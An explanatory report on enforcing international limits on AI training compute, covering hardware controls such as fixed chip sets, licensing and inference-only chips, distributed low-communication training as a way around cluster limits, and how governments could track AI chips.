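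Scher and colleagues reject monitoring home computers, so governments would have to stop lowering the limit before it covered those machines, and then accept a growing risk. A research ban that blocked 80% of progress would postpone that point to about 21 years at the threefold rate, but to less than six at the 60-fold rate.

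## Chips and networks built to prevent large-scale training

A legal limit works only if someone notices when an owner exceeds it. Some researchers therefore want to build the limit into the equipment, so that a large collection of chips could not train a frontier model even if nobody was monitoring it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways of controlling AI through hardware. Most of the methods governments could use today involve monitoring or paperwork, while most devices that would physically stop a forbidden training run still need research.

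### Fast links inside a small group

In 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed the "fixed set", an approved group of chips with fast links inside it and slow links to everything else. The slow links are meant to hinder large-scale training while still allowing inference. A group with enough memory for a finished model can answer users on its own, so only questions and answers have to pass in and out. A frontier training run needs hundreds of such groups, which ordinarily exchange corrections to the model in every cycle.

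*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a group of 128 chips. If these were H100s, they could hold a model with about five trillion weights at 16 bits, though serving users would take up some of that memory. At 40% utilisation, the group on its own would need about 313 years for a training run of Grok 4's size. But it could complete 10^24 operations in under eight months, so limiting groups to 128 chips would not be enough to enforce MIRI's much lower training limit.

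The chips themselves could enforce the restriction by identifying their neighbours and blocking fast data exchange with any other chips. Nobody has built such a chip, and Ansari rates the idea as speculative. Scher and Thiergart would instead use ordinary network equipment. Owners would link each group of chips to the others only through slow connections, and inspectors would make sure that nobody reconnected the fast ones.

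Scher and Thiergart think this would probably need only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would need access to the building but would not have to see the owner's code, which is an advantage over the pacing plans in which auditors judge each workload. But the owner could expel the inspectors and restore the fast connections soon afterward.

### How slow the outside connection must be

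Suppose a developer trains a model with a trillion weights on many groups of 128 H100s, and each training cycle takes ten seconds of calculation. Each group's corrections to the weights fill about two terabytes. The group has to send them and then receive the averages, so about four terabytes cross its boundary in each cycle. The table assumes that chips can calculate and exchange data at the same time, so the run slows only when the exchange takes longer than ten seconds.

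| Total connection out of the group | Time for one exchange | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| 6,400 gigabytes per second, an ordinary AI network | 0.6 seconds | None |
| 400 gigabytes per second | 10 seconds | None |
| 128 gigabytes per second | 31 seconds | 3 times slower |
| 4 gigabytes per second | 17 minutes | 100 times slower |
| 0.0125 gigabytes per second, like home broadband | 3.7 days | 32,000 times slower |

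In this example, a modest cut to the speed of the outside connection doesn't slow training, because the network has spare capacity. The connection can become 16 times slower before training slows at all, and it has to become 1,600 times slower to make training 100 times slower. Real runs would start to slow somewhat earlier, since chips cannot overlap all their communication with calculation.

The effect of a limit also depends on whether it applies to each chip or to the whole group. Ansari describes a proposal, from a US Commerce Department request for comments, to keep communication outside the group below one gigabyte per second. If each of the 128 chips could send that much, the group would have 128 gigabytes per second and training would be only about three times slower. If the whole group had to share one gigabyte per second, training would be 400 times slower.

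Inference needs far less bandwidth than training. If each chip generated 2,000 tokens a second, the whole group would output about a megabyte of text per second, a twelfth of the capacity of the slowest connection in the table. But loading a new trillion-weight model over that connection would take almost two days, and generating video would need more bandwidth than generating text.

Large models may also become too big for the permitted groups of chips. Before answering, a model processes the user's prompt, a stage called prefill. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (2026) explains that prefill, like training, involves large messages that need high bandwidth per chip, and that AI work increasingly requires fast connections beyond a single machine. Regulators might therefore have to permit larger groups, each of which could do more training on its own.

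Developers could also exchange corrections less often. With one exchange every 500 cycles, a connection of four gigabytes per second would add at most 20% to the training time, while the slowest connection in the table would still make training more than 60 times slower. A strict cap therefore leaves a much larger safety margin than a loose one if low-communication training works for frontier models.

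Fixed sets do less to prevent reinforcement learning. Hundreds of sets could run a model on practice tasks and send its attempts, as text, to one set that updates the weights. At four gigabytes per second, each set could receive the new weights in about eight minutes. Somala argues in *Ban the H20* that inference has become a driver of AI progress, partly because reasoning models produce data for training their successors. A network designed to permit inference would also permit the production of this data.

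### The 2022 export rule and DeepSeek's H800s

American export controls provided the nearest thing to a real test. In October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that reached both a calculating speed slightly below that of Nvidia's A100 and a data rate to other chips of 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia could avoid the restriction by slowing only the links between chips. Its H800, made for the Chinese market, matched the H100's speed on AI work but exchanged data with neighbouring chips at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900.

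DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The main training run took about 2.7 million chip-hours, or 54 days. That works out to about 35% of the chips' rated 16-bit speed, slightly more than the 31% that the Alps engineers achieved with unrestricted chips. The comparison overstates DeepSeek's efficiency, because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chips process twice as fast.

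To adapt to the slower links, DeepSeek's engineers avoided tensor parallelism, the method that depends most on fast connections between neighbouring chips, and reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for managing communication. Nobody has published results for the same run on H100s, so it is not known how much the restriction hindered training. It did not stop a skilled company from training a model close to the state of the art.

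But the case is weak evidence against fixed sets. The rule cut link speeds by slightly more than half, whereas a fixed set would make outside connections hundreds or thousands of times slower. The rule slowed only the links inside each server, which a fixed set would leave fast. Each H800 still had a 400-gigabit connection to the network between servers. V3 was also a fairly small project, trained with about 150 times less computation than Grok 4.

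In October 2023 the Commerce Department replaced its bandwidth test with limits on calculating speed, so Nvidia could no longer sell the H800 to China without a licence. The H20, which replaced the H800, is slower but has links as fast as the H100's. Somala criticizes the new rules for leaving China with good hardware for inference. That would be a failure if the goal were to slow China's whole AI industry, but a fixed set is meant to allow inference while preventing large-scale training.

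### Room for scientific computing

In April 2026, Ansari found no published analysis of which bandwidth limit would prevent frontier training and still allow legitimate scientific computing. None appears to have come out by December.

There may be no single bandwidth limit that prevents large-scale training and still allows other large computations. Some scientific programs divide their data among all the chips in a supercomputer and rearrange it at every step, so each group of chips has to send most of its data to the others. A group of 128 H100s with half its memory full holds about five terabytes. It can send that out in under a second on an ordinary network, but would need 21 minutes at four gigabytes per second.

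The cap that makes training 100 times slower could therefore make such a program up to 1,600 times slower, because the program has no spare network capacity. Many other simulations would slow down less, such as weather models, which mostly exchange data along the edges of neighbouring regions. But any cap mild enough for the most demanding programs would probably leave AI training almost unaffected.

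Exempting some sites is a more promising answer. Many scientific projects fit within 128 chips, and larger ones could run on supervised supercomputers with normal networks. In an opinion article for Mint, an Indian business newspaper, Barry Eichengreen, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, suggest internationally governed "scientific preserves" for declared and transparent research. Inspectors would still have to check that nobody was training a forbidden model there.

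### Chips that need permission to run

Another approach is to make chips stop working unless a regulator regularly renews their licence. Ansari describes a detailed design by James Petrie, which works roughly as follows:

1. The chip generates a random number, and its owner passes this to the regulator.
2. The regulator signs a digital licence for that number.
3. The chip checks the signature against a key built into its circuits and tops up a usage allowance.
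4. The allowance falls as the chip works. If it reaches zero, the chip begins to malfunction.

The random number prevents an owner from reusing an old licence. Petrie would put thousands of separate locks on each chip, each controlling a small but essential part of the circuit, so that breaking one would achieve little. Each lock needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 locks would add at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

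A different design puts one secure processor in a sealed case with the AI chip and passes all the chip's data through it. The processor could count operations, check licences and control which other chips the AI chip communicates with, including by limiting it to a fixed set. If someone opened the case, the processor could destroy its secret keys or permanently disable the AI chip. Nobody has published how much this arrangement would slow the chip down.

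Kulp and colleagues propose letting unlicensed chips run at 1% of their normal speed. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would then need 40 years instead of 146 days to complete a training run of Grok 4's size. Intel has already sold similarly locked processors, with features that customers pay to unlock.

Part of the technology already exists. The H100 has built-in cryptographic keys, accepts only firmware (the basic software stored on a chip) with a valid signature, and can count its own operations. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) estimates that existing chips with certain fairly common security features could support licensing within a year through a firmware update. But commercial security features mostly protect customers' data from outsiders, while a licensing system has to resist attacks by the chip's owner, who may be a government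 with a well-equipped laboratory.

The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) suggests making chips tamper-evident as a more feasible step. An owner might still break into such a chip but could not hide the damage, which could be enough where inspectors visit from time to time. O'Gara and colleagues point out that even fully secure chips would have to work with many different network layouts.

The length of a licence would determine how much computing an owner could do after a regulator decided to stop them. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform about 10^26 operations in a month, so a monthly licence would allow a fifth of the computation used to train Grok 4. Licences would have to expire after seven hours to keep the same chips within MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations. With licences that short, a failure at the licensing office could shut down everyone's AI systems, including those in hospitals.

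Licences also do not limit the size of a cluster unless regulators know which chips work together. A hundred companies with small allowances could combine their chips for one large run. A government that controls the signing key could also authorise its own violations. Petrie and colleagues therefore suggest requiring signatures from several governments, but Ansari finds no prototype of such a system and no agreement on what happens when one government fails to respond.

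### Chips that can only run finished models

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" in a working paper. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. Two of the researchers, Fithian and Holliday, discussed the proposal in a Nautilus interview, *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Holliday explains there that inference-only chips would restrict certain operations that training needs. The chips could also block any model that had not passed safety standards. The pause would last about ten years and require both the United States and China to take part.

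The strictest version builds a model's structure and weights into the circuits. A chip like this cannot train a different model because it cannot change its weights. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday say that model-specific chips already exist but are not very attractive commercially, since companies replace their models often. A pause would make these chips a better investment. But if researchers later found a dangerous flaw in the model, its developer could not correct the weights without making new chips.

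A more flexible inference chip would be harder to secure. Training and inference both consist largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, so designers would have to block training without slowing down the calculations that users need. Engineers have not ruled out that a determined owner could combine the permitted operations into a slower form of training. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart listed inference-only chips among the mechanisms whose development would have to start early.

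Until the new chips were available, governments would have to find and register most of the old ones and set them up to make training difficult. Fithian thinks this is feasible because the chips are expensive and appear in sales and tax records. He estimates that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train Astra, which would be hard to disguise as ordinary business.

Better training methods would shrink that advantage. If efficiency tripled each year, a developer could match Astra in the same time with about 11,000 of those chips after two years, 400 after five and two after ten. But the pause would probably slow research into methods, and surpassing Astra would take more chips than matching it. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday acknowledge that how long the pause can last depends on how fast efficiency improves, and that violations could become easier to hide. A ten-year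 pause would therefore need either very slow progress in methods or the removal of almost all the old chips.

Stopping training would also leave the dangers of existing models, such as the misuse and uncontrolled AI research that *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) mentions. Astra would run as well on an inference-only chip as on the chips used to train it.

In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) cautions against putting most technical and political effort into confirming that chips run only permitted models. The alternative, checking that training stays within agreed limits, is probably harder, but it would allow some training to continue, which could make an agreement easier for governments to accept.

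### Chips that slow down on command

A milder intervention would slow a chip without switching it off. Ma, Forzani and two colleagues at Princeton describe circuits that restrict a chip's access to its own memory in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026). The circuits are intended to slow an AI system while people investigate whether it is behaving dangerously. A trusted authority could activate them with a signed order, and the owner's software would have no access to the controls.

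The researchers simulated an Nvidia A100 running parts of several language models. When they cut the fast on-chip memory to an eighth of its size, the chip processed prompts up to 80% more slowly but wrote answers at almost the same speed. Making that memory respond more slowly mainly slowed the writing of answers instead. The chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, well under a thousandth of a second.

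An 80% cut would make a cluster of 100,000 chips work like one of 20,000. Training Grok 4 would take two years instead of 146 days, though an owner with five times as many chips could still finish in 146 days. The experiments did not include training. Training, like prompt processing, involves large batches of calculations, so restricting memory size would probably slow it too, but would also slow ordinary use. Throttling is therefore more useful for handling an emergency than for permanently separating training from inference.

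### How long replacement would take

Some of these mechanisms could work with chips that owners already have, while others would affect only new ones.

| Mechanism | How soon it could be ready | What happens to installed chips |
|---|---|---|
| Slow connections around each group | As soon as owners rewire their networks and inspectors can monitor them | They stay in use |
| Fixed sets built into chips | No estimate, because nobody has a working design | Owners have to replace them |
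| Licences through firmware | Within a year | Those with the right security features get an update |
| Secure processor beside the chip | Under two years to design and test one version | Engineers add the processor to each chip |
| Licence checks inside the chip | 18 months to 4 years, then about 4 more to become widespread | Owners have to replace them |
| Inference-only chips | Model-specific ones exist; flexible ones need development | Governments register them and phase them out |
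| Throttling circuits | No estimate; the design exists only in simulation | Owners have to replace them |

On an estimate by Aarne and colleagues, which Ansari cites, chips with built-in licence checks would be widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035 if development began in early 2027. Even if training efficiency only tripled each year, a developer would need about 420 times less computation to reach a given ability by mid-2032. A limit that relied on new chips alone could therefore come too late.

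Old chips would also remain a problem after restricted chips became common. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and all new chips were restricted, the unrestricted chips would provide only a sixteenth of that power after four years, but their number would have fallen only as they wore out. A company that owned a million H100s could still use them for a frontier training run unless someone had rewired, modified or removed them.

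Governments also need the cooperation of the few companies that make advanced chips, and Ansari warns that manufacturing may become less concentrated while engineers are still developing the controls. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes an incentive for manufacturers to act sooner. The United States would keep its current export restrictions and extend them only for chips without approved security features, such as location checks, licences or fixed sets. A manufacturer that built the limits into its chips could sell them in more countries than a competitor that did not.

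## Whether training can be spread over many small clusters

A limit on cluster size works only if training strong AI models requires large clusters. If a developer could train one on hundreds of small clusters connected by ordinary internet lines, every cluster could stay below the limit. Ansari calls this the strongest sceptical position in the literature. He warns that if methods for distributed training keep improving, governments could within a decade lose the ability to detect frontier training runs.

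Companies already train single models across distant sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) calls this "distributed" training when one organisation coordinates it. In "decentralised" training, many independent owners contribute chips and no central organisation is in charge. A government can order a company to stop training, but a fully decentralised project would have nobody in charge to order. No project was fully decentralised by mid-2025.

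The objection that training can be spread out concerns sites small enough to escape a cluster limit. Linking a few enormous sites would not get around the limit. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes an illustrative 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, each site would hold about 600,000 H100s, several times the highest threshold in the American proposals.

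### Training separately and combining the results

In ordinary training, all the copies of a model average their corrections after every step. In low-communication training, they do so only occasionally:

1. Every group of chips starts with an identical copy of the model.
2. Each group trains its copy on its own share of the text for, say, 500 steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each group works out how far its weights have moved since the start and sends that change to the others.
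4. The groups average the changes, update their copies and begin again.

A model with 100 billion weights produces 200 gigabytes of updates at 16 bits per weight. Over a connection of 25 gigabits per second, the figure in MIRI's definition of a cluster, sending them takes 64 seconds. If a step takes ten seconds of calculation and the chips have to wait for the exchange, training takes more than seven times as long. If the groups exchange updates only once every 500 steps, the exchange adds 64 seconds to every 83 minutes of calculation, or 1.3%.

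Home internet connections are far slower. At 100 megabits per second, one exchange would take almost four and a half hours, so the run would still take about four times as long as it would without waiting. Researchers therefore also compress the updates, such as by using fewer bits per number or sending only the largest changes. Making the updates 100 times smaller would cut the exchange to under three minutes.

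These savings reduce the quality of the model. Copies that train separately drift towards different solutions, and the average of two good solutions can be worse than either. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, compares this to descending two parallel valleys, where the average of the two positions may be on the hill between them. Compression also adds small errors, though researchers can store what they left out and include it in a later update.

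### What the experiments have achieved

Most of this work builds on DiLoCo, a method from 2023. Its developers found that groups could train alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss of quality, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). This reduced communication by a factor of 500.

In 2024, the startup Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on chips spread across several continents and connected at typical internet speeds. Each group of chips trained for 100 steps, which took about 38 minutes, and then spent seven minutes exchanging updates as 8-bit numbers, so communication took up about 16% of the run.

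Epoch AI finds that INTELLECT-1 scored about as well as a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that was released around the same time and took a similar amount of computation to train. On that comparison, low-communication training did little to reduce the model's quality. Kryś and colleagues note that INTELLECT-1 did worse on tests than other models of its size, but size is a poor basis for comparison because the developers of those models may have used much more computation.

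Streaming DiLoCo, published in 2025, removes much of the waiting. The groups exchange one part of the model at a time while they continue training, instead of stopping to exchange all of it. With 4-bit updates, the method needs about one-hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary training. Decoupled DiLoCo, a 2026 version, keeps a run going when some hardware fails and can combine different types of chips.

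The largest published training run based on DiLoCo as of May 2026 produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion weights, and took 4.8 x 10^23 operations. Its developers compressed the updates by a factor of 146 with negligible loss of quality, and the chips spent 94.5% of the time calculating. The model performed about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B, from 2023, after training on much less text. This shows that the method works at a useful scale, but not that it matches ordinary training, because better data and algorithms since 2023 could explain part of the result.

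Training Grok 4 took about 1,000 times as much computation as training Covenant-72B. But Covenant-72B used 48 times the amount above which a developer would need approval under MIRI's proposed limits, and almost half of the 10^24 operations at which the ban would begin.

Developers can also spread out reinforcement learning. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect used more than 800 contributing machines to generate attempts at problems, and an existing model with 32 billion weights learned from those attempts. The machines that generated attempts did four times as much computation as those that updated the weights. A later evaluation suggested that the finished model was worse than the original, but Kryś and colleagues say it is unclear whether decentralisation was the cause. If the approach works, it will be harder to restrict than ordinary training.

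### How quickly the gap might close

Since 2020, the computation used in the largest decentralised training projects has grown about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training. Epoch AI calculated in December 2025 that decentralised projects would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued, though it doubts they will continue that long. It thinks training at frontier scale over the internet is probably technically feasible, but that decentralised developers are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade.

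The largest active network Epoch AI found at the time had about a 300th of the useful speed of a frontier data center. To estimate how far such networks could grow, Epoch AI looked at Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins. At its peak, that project's computers could have performed 2 x 10^25 operations in 100 days, about as many as GPT-4's training took. Kryś and colleagues caution that protein simulation is very different from AI training, so a volunteer network with the same rated speed might get much less training done.

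A comparison with Bitcoin gives a higher estimate. Participants in its network have invested about $30 billion in equipment, enough to pay for an AI site that could do a training run of 3 x 10^27 operations. But Bitcoin pays its participants directly, and it is not clear what would attract as much money to a shared AI model. Both comparisons also assume that such a network is legal, so they are little help in estimating how many chips a secret project could gather while governments were looking for them.

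### Why more sites need more chips

Low-communication training reduces the data that chips exchange but not the number of operations needed to train a model. It usually requires more operations, because quality falls as the number of groups of chips rises. Epoch AI reports that going from one group to eight has the same effect on quality as dividing the training computation by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run with 10,000 groups would need about six times as much computation as an ordinary one.

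This penalty makes a low cluster limit more effective than a high one. A training run of Grok 4's size would take 40,000 H100s one year at a single site, at 40% utilisation. The table shows how many sites and chips a developer would need to finish the run in a year if each site had to stay within a given limit. It uses Epoch AI's penalty and does not account for limits on memory.

| Largest unmonitored cluster | Sites needed | H100s needed in all |
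|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 6 | 56,000 |
| 1,000 H100s | 98 | 98,000 |
| 100 H100s | 1,700 | 170,000 |
| 16 H100s | 17,000 | 270,000 |

A large company could stay under a limit of 10,000 chips by splitting a training run across half a dozen sites, at an extra cost it could easily afford. It could have stayed under the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110, about 101,000 H100s, without splitting the run. MIRI's limit of 16 chips would force the company to use almost seven times as many chips as it would need at one site, and to spread them over thousands of sites. At MIRI's estimate of $500,000 for 16 H100s, the chips alone would cost about $8 billion.

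The last two rows are rough estimates because the penalty is based on experiments with few groups. Better methods could reduce the penalty, and nobody has tested whether it grows at the same rate across thousands of sites.

Running so many sites would also take many people. Meta recorded 419 hardware failures in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, about one per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, 270,000 chips would have almost 130 failures a day. The training software can continue without a failed machine, but someone eventually has to repair or replace it. Epoch AI considers unreliable machines and a lack of trust between participants solvable problems for an open project. A secret project would find them harder to solve because it could not freely recruit staff or outside contributors.

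### The reason for MIRI's memory limit

Each group in DiLoCo normally holds a complete copy of the model, so the memory of a single cluster limits the model's size. Training needs much more memory than running the model, because the chips also have to store the corrections and other working data. In Rahman's model, the 1,280 gigabytes of memory on 16 H100s are enough to train a model with about 91 billion weights. That is 14 bytes per weight, compared with two for running the model at 16 bits.

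MIRI's original definition of a covered cluster was based only on speed. Some older chips have as much memory as an H100 but are much slower, so an owner could legally have had several times the memory of 16 H100s without any monitoring. That was enough memory to train a model with about 240 billion weights. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that this is why MIRI added the memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes in April 2026.

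Extra training helps a small model less and less. By a common rule of thumb, a developer gets the most from a given amount of computation with about 20 tokens of text per weight. For a model with 91 billion weights, that is 1.8 trillion tokens and almost exactly 10^24 operations, the point at which MIRI's training ban begins. Training the model further would still improve it, but the developer would get a better model by using the same total computation to train a larger one.

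By the same rule, a run of 10^26 operations calls for a model with about 900 billion weights, which would need ten times the permitted memory. A developer that used the smaller model instead would have to train it on about 180 trillion tokens, 12 times as many as were used for DeepSeek-V3. Most developers could not find that much good text and would have to repeat some of it, which makes training less efficient.

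The memory limit is particularly strict for designs like DeepSeek-V3's, which use only some of their weights for each token but must keep all of them in memory. At 14 bytes per weight, training a model of that size would need about 9.4 terabytes of memory, seven times the limit.

A developer could split one model across several clusters. The startup Pluralis has trained a model with 8 billion weights this way over the internet. But the clusters then have to exchange intermediate results, and compressing those results reduces quality further. Because of the memory limit, a developer doing a large distributed run must either use a model that is too small or accept the losses from splitting a larger one.

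### What a distributed run could achieve under the limits

Rahman, who works at MIRI, built a computer model to estimate how much training a well-funded developer could do in two years with clusters below the limit and ordinary internet connections. He estimates that the hardware would cost about $1.6 million for 10^24 operations, $31 million for 10^25 and $3.8 billion for 10^26. The memory limit would raise the cost for 10^25 operations by roughly 50% and require about five times as many clusters to produce an equally good model.

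These totals account for the efficiency lost by separating the clusters, but not for the model being too small. When Rahman corrects for both, the $31 million project is equivalent to about 6.4 x 10^24 operations of ordinary training and the $3.8 billion project to about 2.1 x 10^25. Spending 120 times as much would therefore yield only about three times as much effective training.

Rahman concludes that distributed training could produce models as capable as those at the frontier. His corrected figures give only limited support for this, since his most expensive project would be equivalent to less than a twentieth of the computation used to train Grok 4. Better methods would narrow the gap in ability, but they would also help developers with large clusters. Rahman notes that his correction is too harsh for models that are only slightly too small, because developers often choose a smaller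 model to save money when running it. But at the largest scale, the model would be far too small.

The model is most useful for showing that a cluster limit alone can't reliably enforce a training limit of 10^24 operations. A single permitted cluster can reach that total in two years, and a few working together would be much faster. MIRI's limits are a far more serious obstacle to a private group that wants to get close to the frontier, though a government could still afford to try.

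Rahman's estimates are also uncertain because they extend results from small experiments. The experiments behind his main efficiency figures used at most 16 copies of models with at most 16 billion weights, whereas his projections involve up to 250 times as many copies. He assumes the developer has enough text and all the clusters finish each round together. New methods could make distributed training work better than he predicts, as happened with Covenant-72B on several measures.

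No one outside MIRI appears to have published an estimate for clusters held to these limits. Epoch AI's review supports the finding that internet speeds do not rule out large training runs, but it assumes an open network and does not consider a memory limit. MIRI and Epoch AI also draw on the same experiments to estimate how much efficiency falls as the number of clusters grows, so their estimates of that loss are not independent.

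### How slower progress could help a violator

Rahman's two-year period comes from a formula for the longest training run worth doing:

longest run in years = 1 / (growth in chip performance + growth in efficiency + growth in spending)

Each growth rate in the formula is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. At recent rates, chip performance per dollar grows 1.37-fold each year, the efficiency of methods grows threefold, and spending on the largest runs grows 3.5-fold. The formula gives about four and a half months, which is less than Epoch AI's 8.6 months because the formula also counts growth in spending.

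If MIRI's agreement reduced the growth rates to 6% for chips, 50% for methods and 3% for spending, the longest worthwhile training run would be about two years. A ban on research therefore gives a secret project more time before its work becomes obsolete, though it also denies the project better methods. Longer runs are more likely to be discovered, so Rahman expects violators to favour shorter ones. He finds that even a six-month run could far exceed the legal training thresholds.

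### Whether the rules are strict enough

MIRI's bandwidth threshold of 25 gigabits per second does not prevent training with methods that need little communication between sites. Rahman estimates that a training run of 10^25 operations over connections of 100 megabits per second would cost only about three times as much as the same run at one site. Lowering the threshold to 100 megabits per second would bring ordinary internet connections under the rule, and slower connections might still be usable for training.

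Governments can set much stricter limits inside a monitored site, where inspectors can cap the speed of connections between groups of chips. In a small test, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026, *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*) found that such a cap withstood an attempt to get around it with DiLoCo. Inspectors cannot apply these caps to clusters that governments have never found.

The proposed rules already cover training spread over many small clusters. MIRI's definition counts chips that work together over a network as one cluster, however slow the connection. The agreement by Scher and colleagues also prohibits owners from breaking up a large cluster to get below the limit, combining unmonitored chips into a larger cluster, or moving them between sites to avoid monitoring. But MIRI acknowledges that a ban may not be enforceable. Having 16 chips in an office is legal, so an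 inspector who finds them would still have to show that they are part of a larger project.

The ban would also affect projects that work in the open. A network like the one behind INTELLECT-1 could not continue unless its owners moved their chips to monitored sites. Supporters of decentralised training hope it will produce jointly owned models, as a counterweight to the largest companies. Kryś and colleagues add that it could let hospitals or companies contribute to a model without handing over private data.

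In April 2026, MIRI wrote that the memory limit closed the loophole and nearly doubled the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model. Rahman is more cautious in a later paper, writing that the limit makes a violation expensive and complicated but not impossible. He rates it moderately effective against both governments and private groups. His assessment is more convincing because a single cluster with the permitted amount of memory can already reach 10^24 operations.

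*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests lowering the permitted cluster size if the memory limit proves insufficient. Halving it to eight H100s and 640 gigabytes would also halve the largest model that fits, to about 45 billion weights. By the rule of 20 tokens per weight, the best amount of training would fall to a quarter, about 2.5 x 10^23 operations. A distributed run would also need more than twice as many sites. But governments would have to supervise many more small owners, and tracking their chips would be harder and more intrusive, according to the paper.

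Spreading a training run over many clusters takes at least as many chips as running it in one place, and usually far more. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect controls on chip sales to remain useful even if controls on large data centers become less so. Scher and Thiergart similarly recommend that governments concentrate on tracking chips rather than rely on finding secret data centers.

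## Whether large clusters can be found and checked

To enforce a limit on cluster size, governments would have to record new chips as they leave the factory, find those already in use, gather them at declared sites, make sure none disappear and check what they are doing. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international agreements and asked how low the limit could go before each of these tasks became impossible. They expect that governments could track new chips and control known ones even under a low limit, but that finding hidden clusters would become impossible first.

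Every chip has a manufacturer and a first buyer, so governments could start by tracing chips rather than searching for buildings, as Scher and Thiergart recommend.

### Recording new chips

New chips are the easiest to track. TSMC makes most of them, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory they need. Scher and colleagues estimate that two or three plants can run the manufacturing process behind most AI chips.

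Under the draft, inspectors would follow each chip from fabrication through testing, packaging and sale until its owner installed it at a declared site. They would also monitor memory production, which would let them cross-check the number of chips reported. An H100 uses five stacks of memory, so five million stacks should yield about a million chips. If the factory reported only 900,000, about 500,000 stacks would be unaccounted for.

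Any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally sell chips to one another but not to outsiders. Sales of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of both the United States and China, because a country could keep using the equipment for years after leaving the agreement.

Most of these chips come from Taiwan, whose diplomatic status complicates any treaty. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan has not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but lets inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) into its nuclear sites, under an arrangement that also involves the United States.

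AI chips are produced in such large numbers that even a small lapse in tracking them could matter. If the world's stock of about 20 million chips doubled in a year, factories would ship about 55,000 a day. One day's output could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about nine months.

Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking would work today, since governments could halt production if tracking failed. But they consider only technical feasibility, not legal or commercial obstacles. China is building its own chip industry, so its factories would have to admit foreign inspectors too.

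### Finding the chips already in use

Owners would have to report every cluster above MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues propose checking these reports against several years of sales records from chipmakers, server manufacturers and distributors. Officials would also interview people who build and maintain data centers, run sting operations against smugglers, and offer money or cheap electricity to owners who moved their chips to monitored sites.

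The authorities would start with the largest clusters because they could break the training ban soonest. The table uses MIRI's assumptions of 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation. Its last column lists some of the methods that Scher and colleagues consider very useful to a government searching its own territory.

| Cluster | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | When MIRI expects to have registered it | Useful methods |
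|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Sales records, satellites, inspections |
| 1,000 H100s | 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records, interviews, inspections |
| 100 H100s | 117 days | Day 100 | Interviews, inspections, sting operations |
| 16 H100s | 2 years | Year 2 | Payments to owners, sting operations, black-market monitoring |

The target dates closely follow the time each cluster would need to reach the training ban. But the draft's legal text gives countries only 120 days to gather all covered clusters at declared sites. On MIRI's timetable, many owners of 16 to 100 chips would still be unregistered more than a year after that deadline.

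Most of these methods also depend on the local government, which can demand records, enter buildings and question residents. They work well against a company that hides chips from its own government, but much less well if the government itself is hiding them, which is what the United States and China would fear most from each other. Each country would then have to rely on satellite images, electricity data, spies, informants and spot checks of sales records.

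Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful against foreign projects of any size. Their draft would cancel confidentiality contracts that stop people from reporting violations and would offer asylum to informants and their families. Relying on whistleblowers seems realistic for a project that employs hundreds of people, but less so for a cluster of 16 chips, which one or two people could run.

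### What outside observers have found

Public researchers have traced most of the world's AI chips to an owner but have located far fewer. According to Epoch AI figures that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, there are about 20.2 million of these chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the company that owns them, and has identified the buildings that house 15%.

A determined search could exceed the 15%, because Epoch AI looked only for large sites it could confirm from permits, company documents and satellite images. Epoch AI could not trace 4.5 million chips to a company, and it attributes 1.12 million of these to China. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of the 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

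Satellites are good at finding large sites. Joshua Clymer tested a program that recognises data centers in satellite images. It found every site in his sample that used more than 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 H100s draw, but missed all four smaller ones. Large data centers have distinctive cooling plants, whereas small ones use much the same equipment as hospitals and supermarkets. Four sites are a very small sample, though, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than public researchers.

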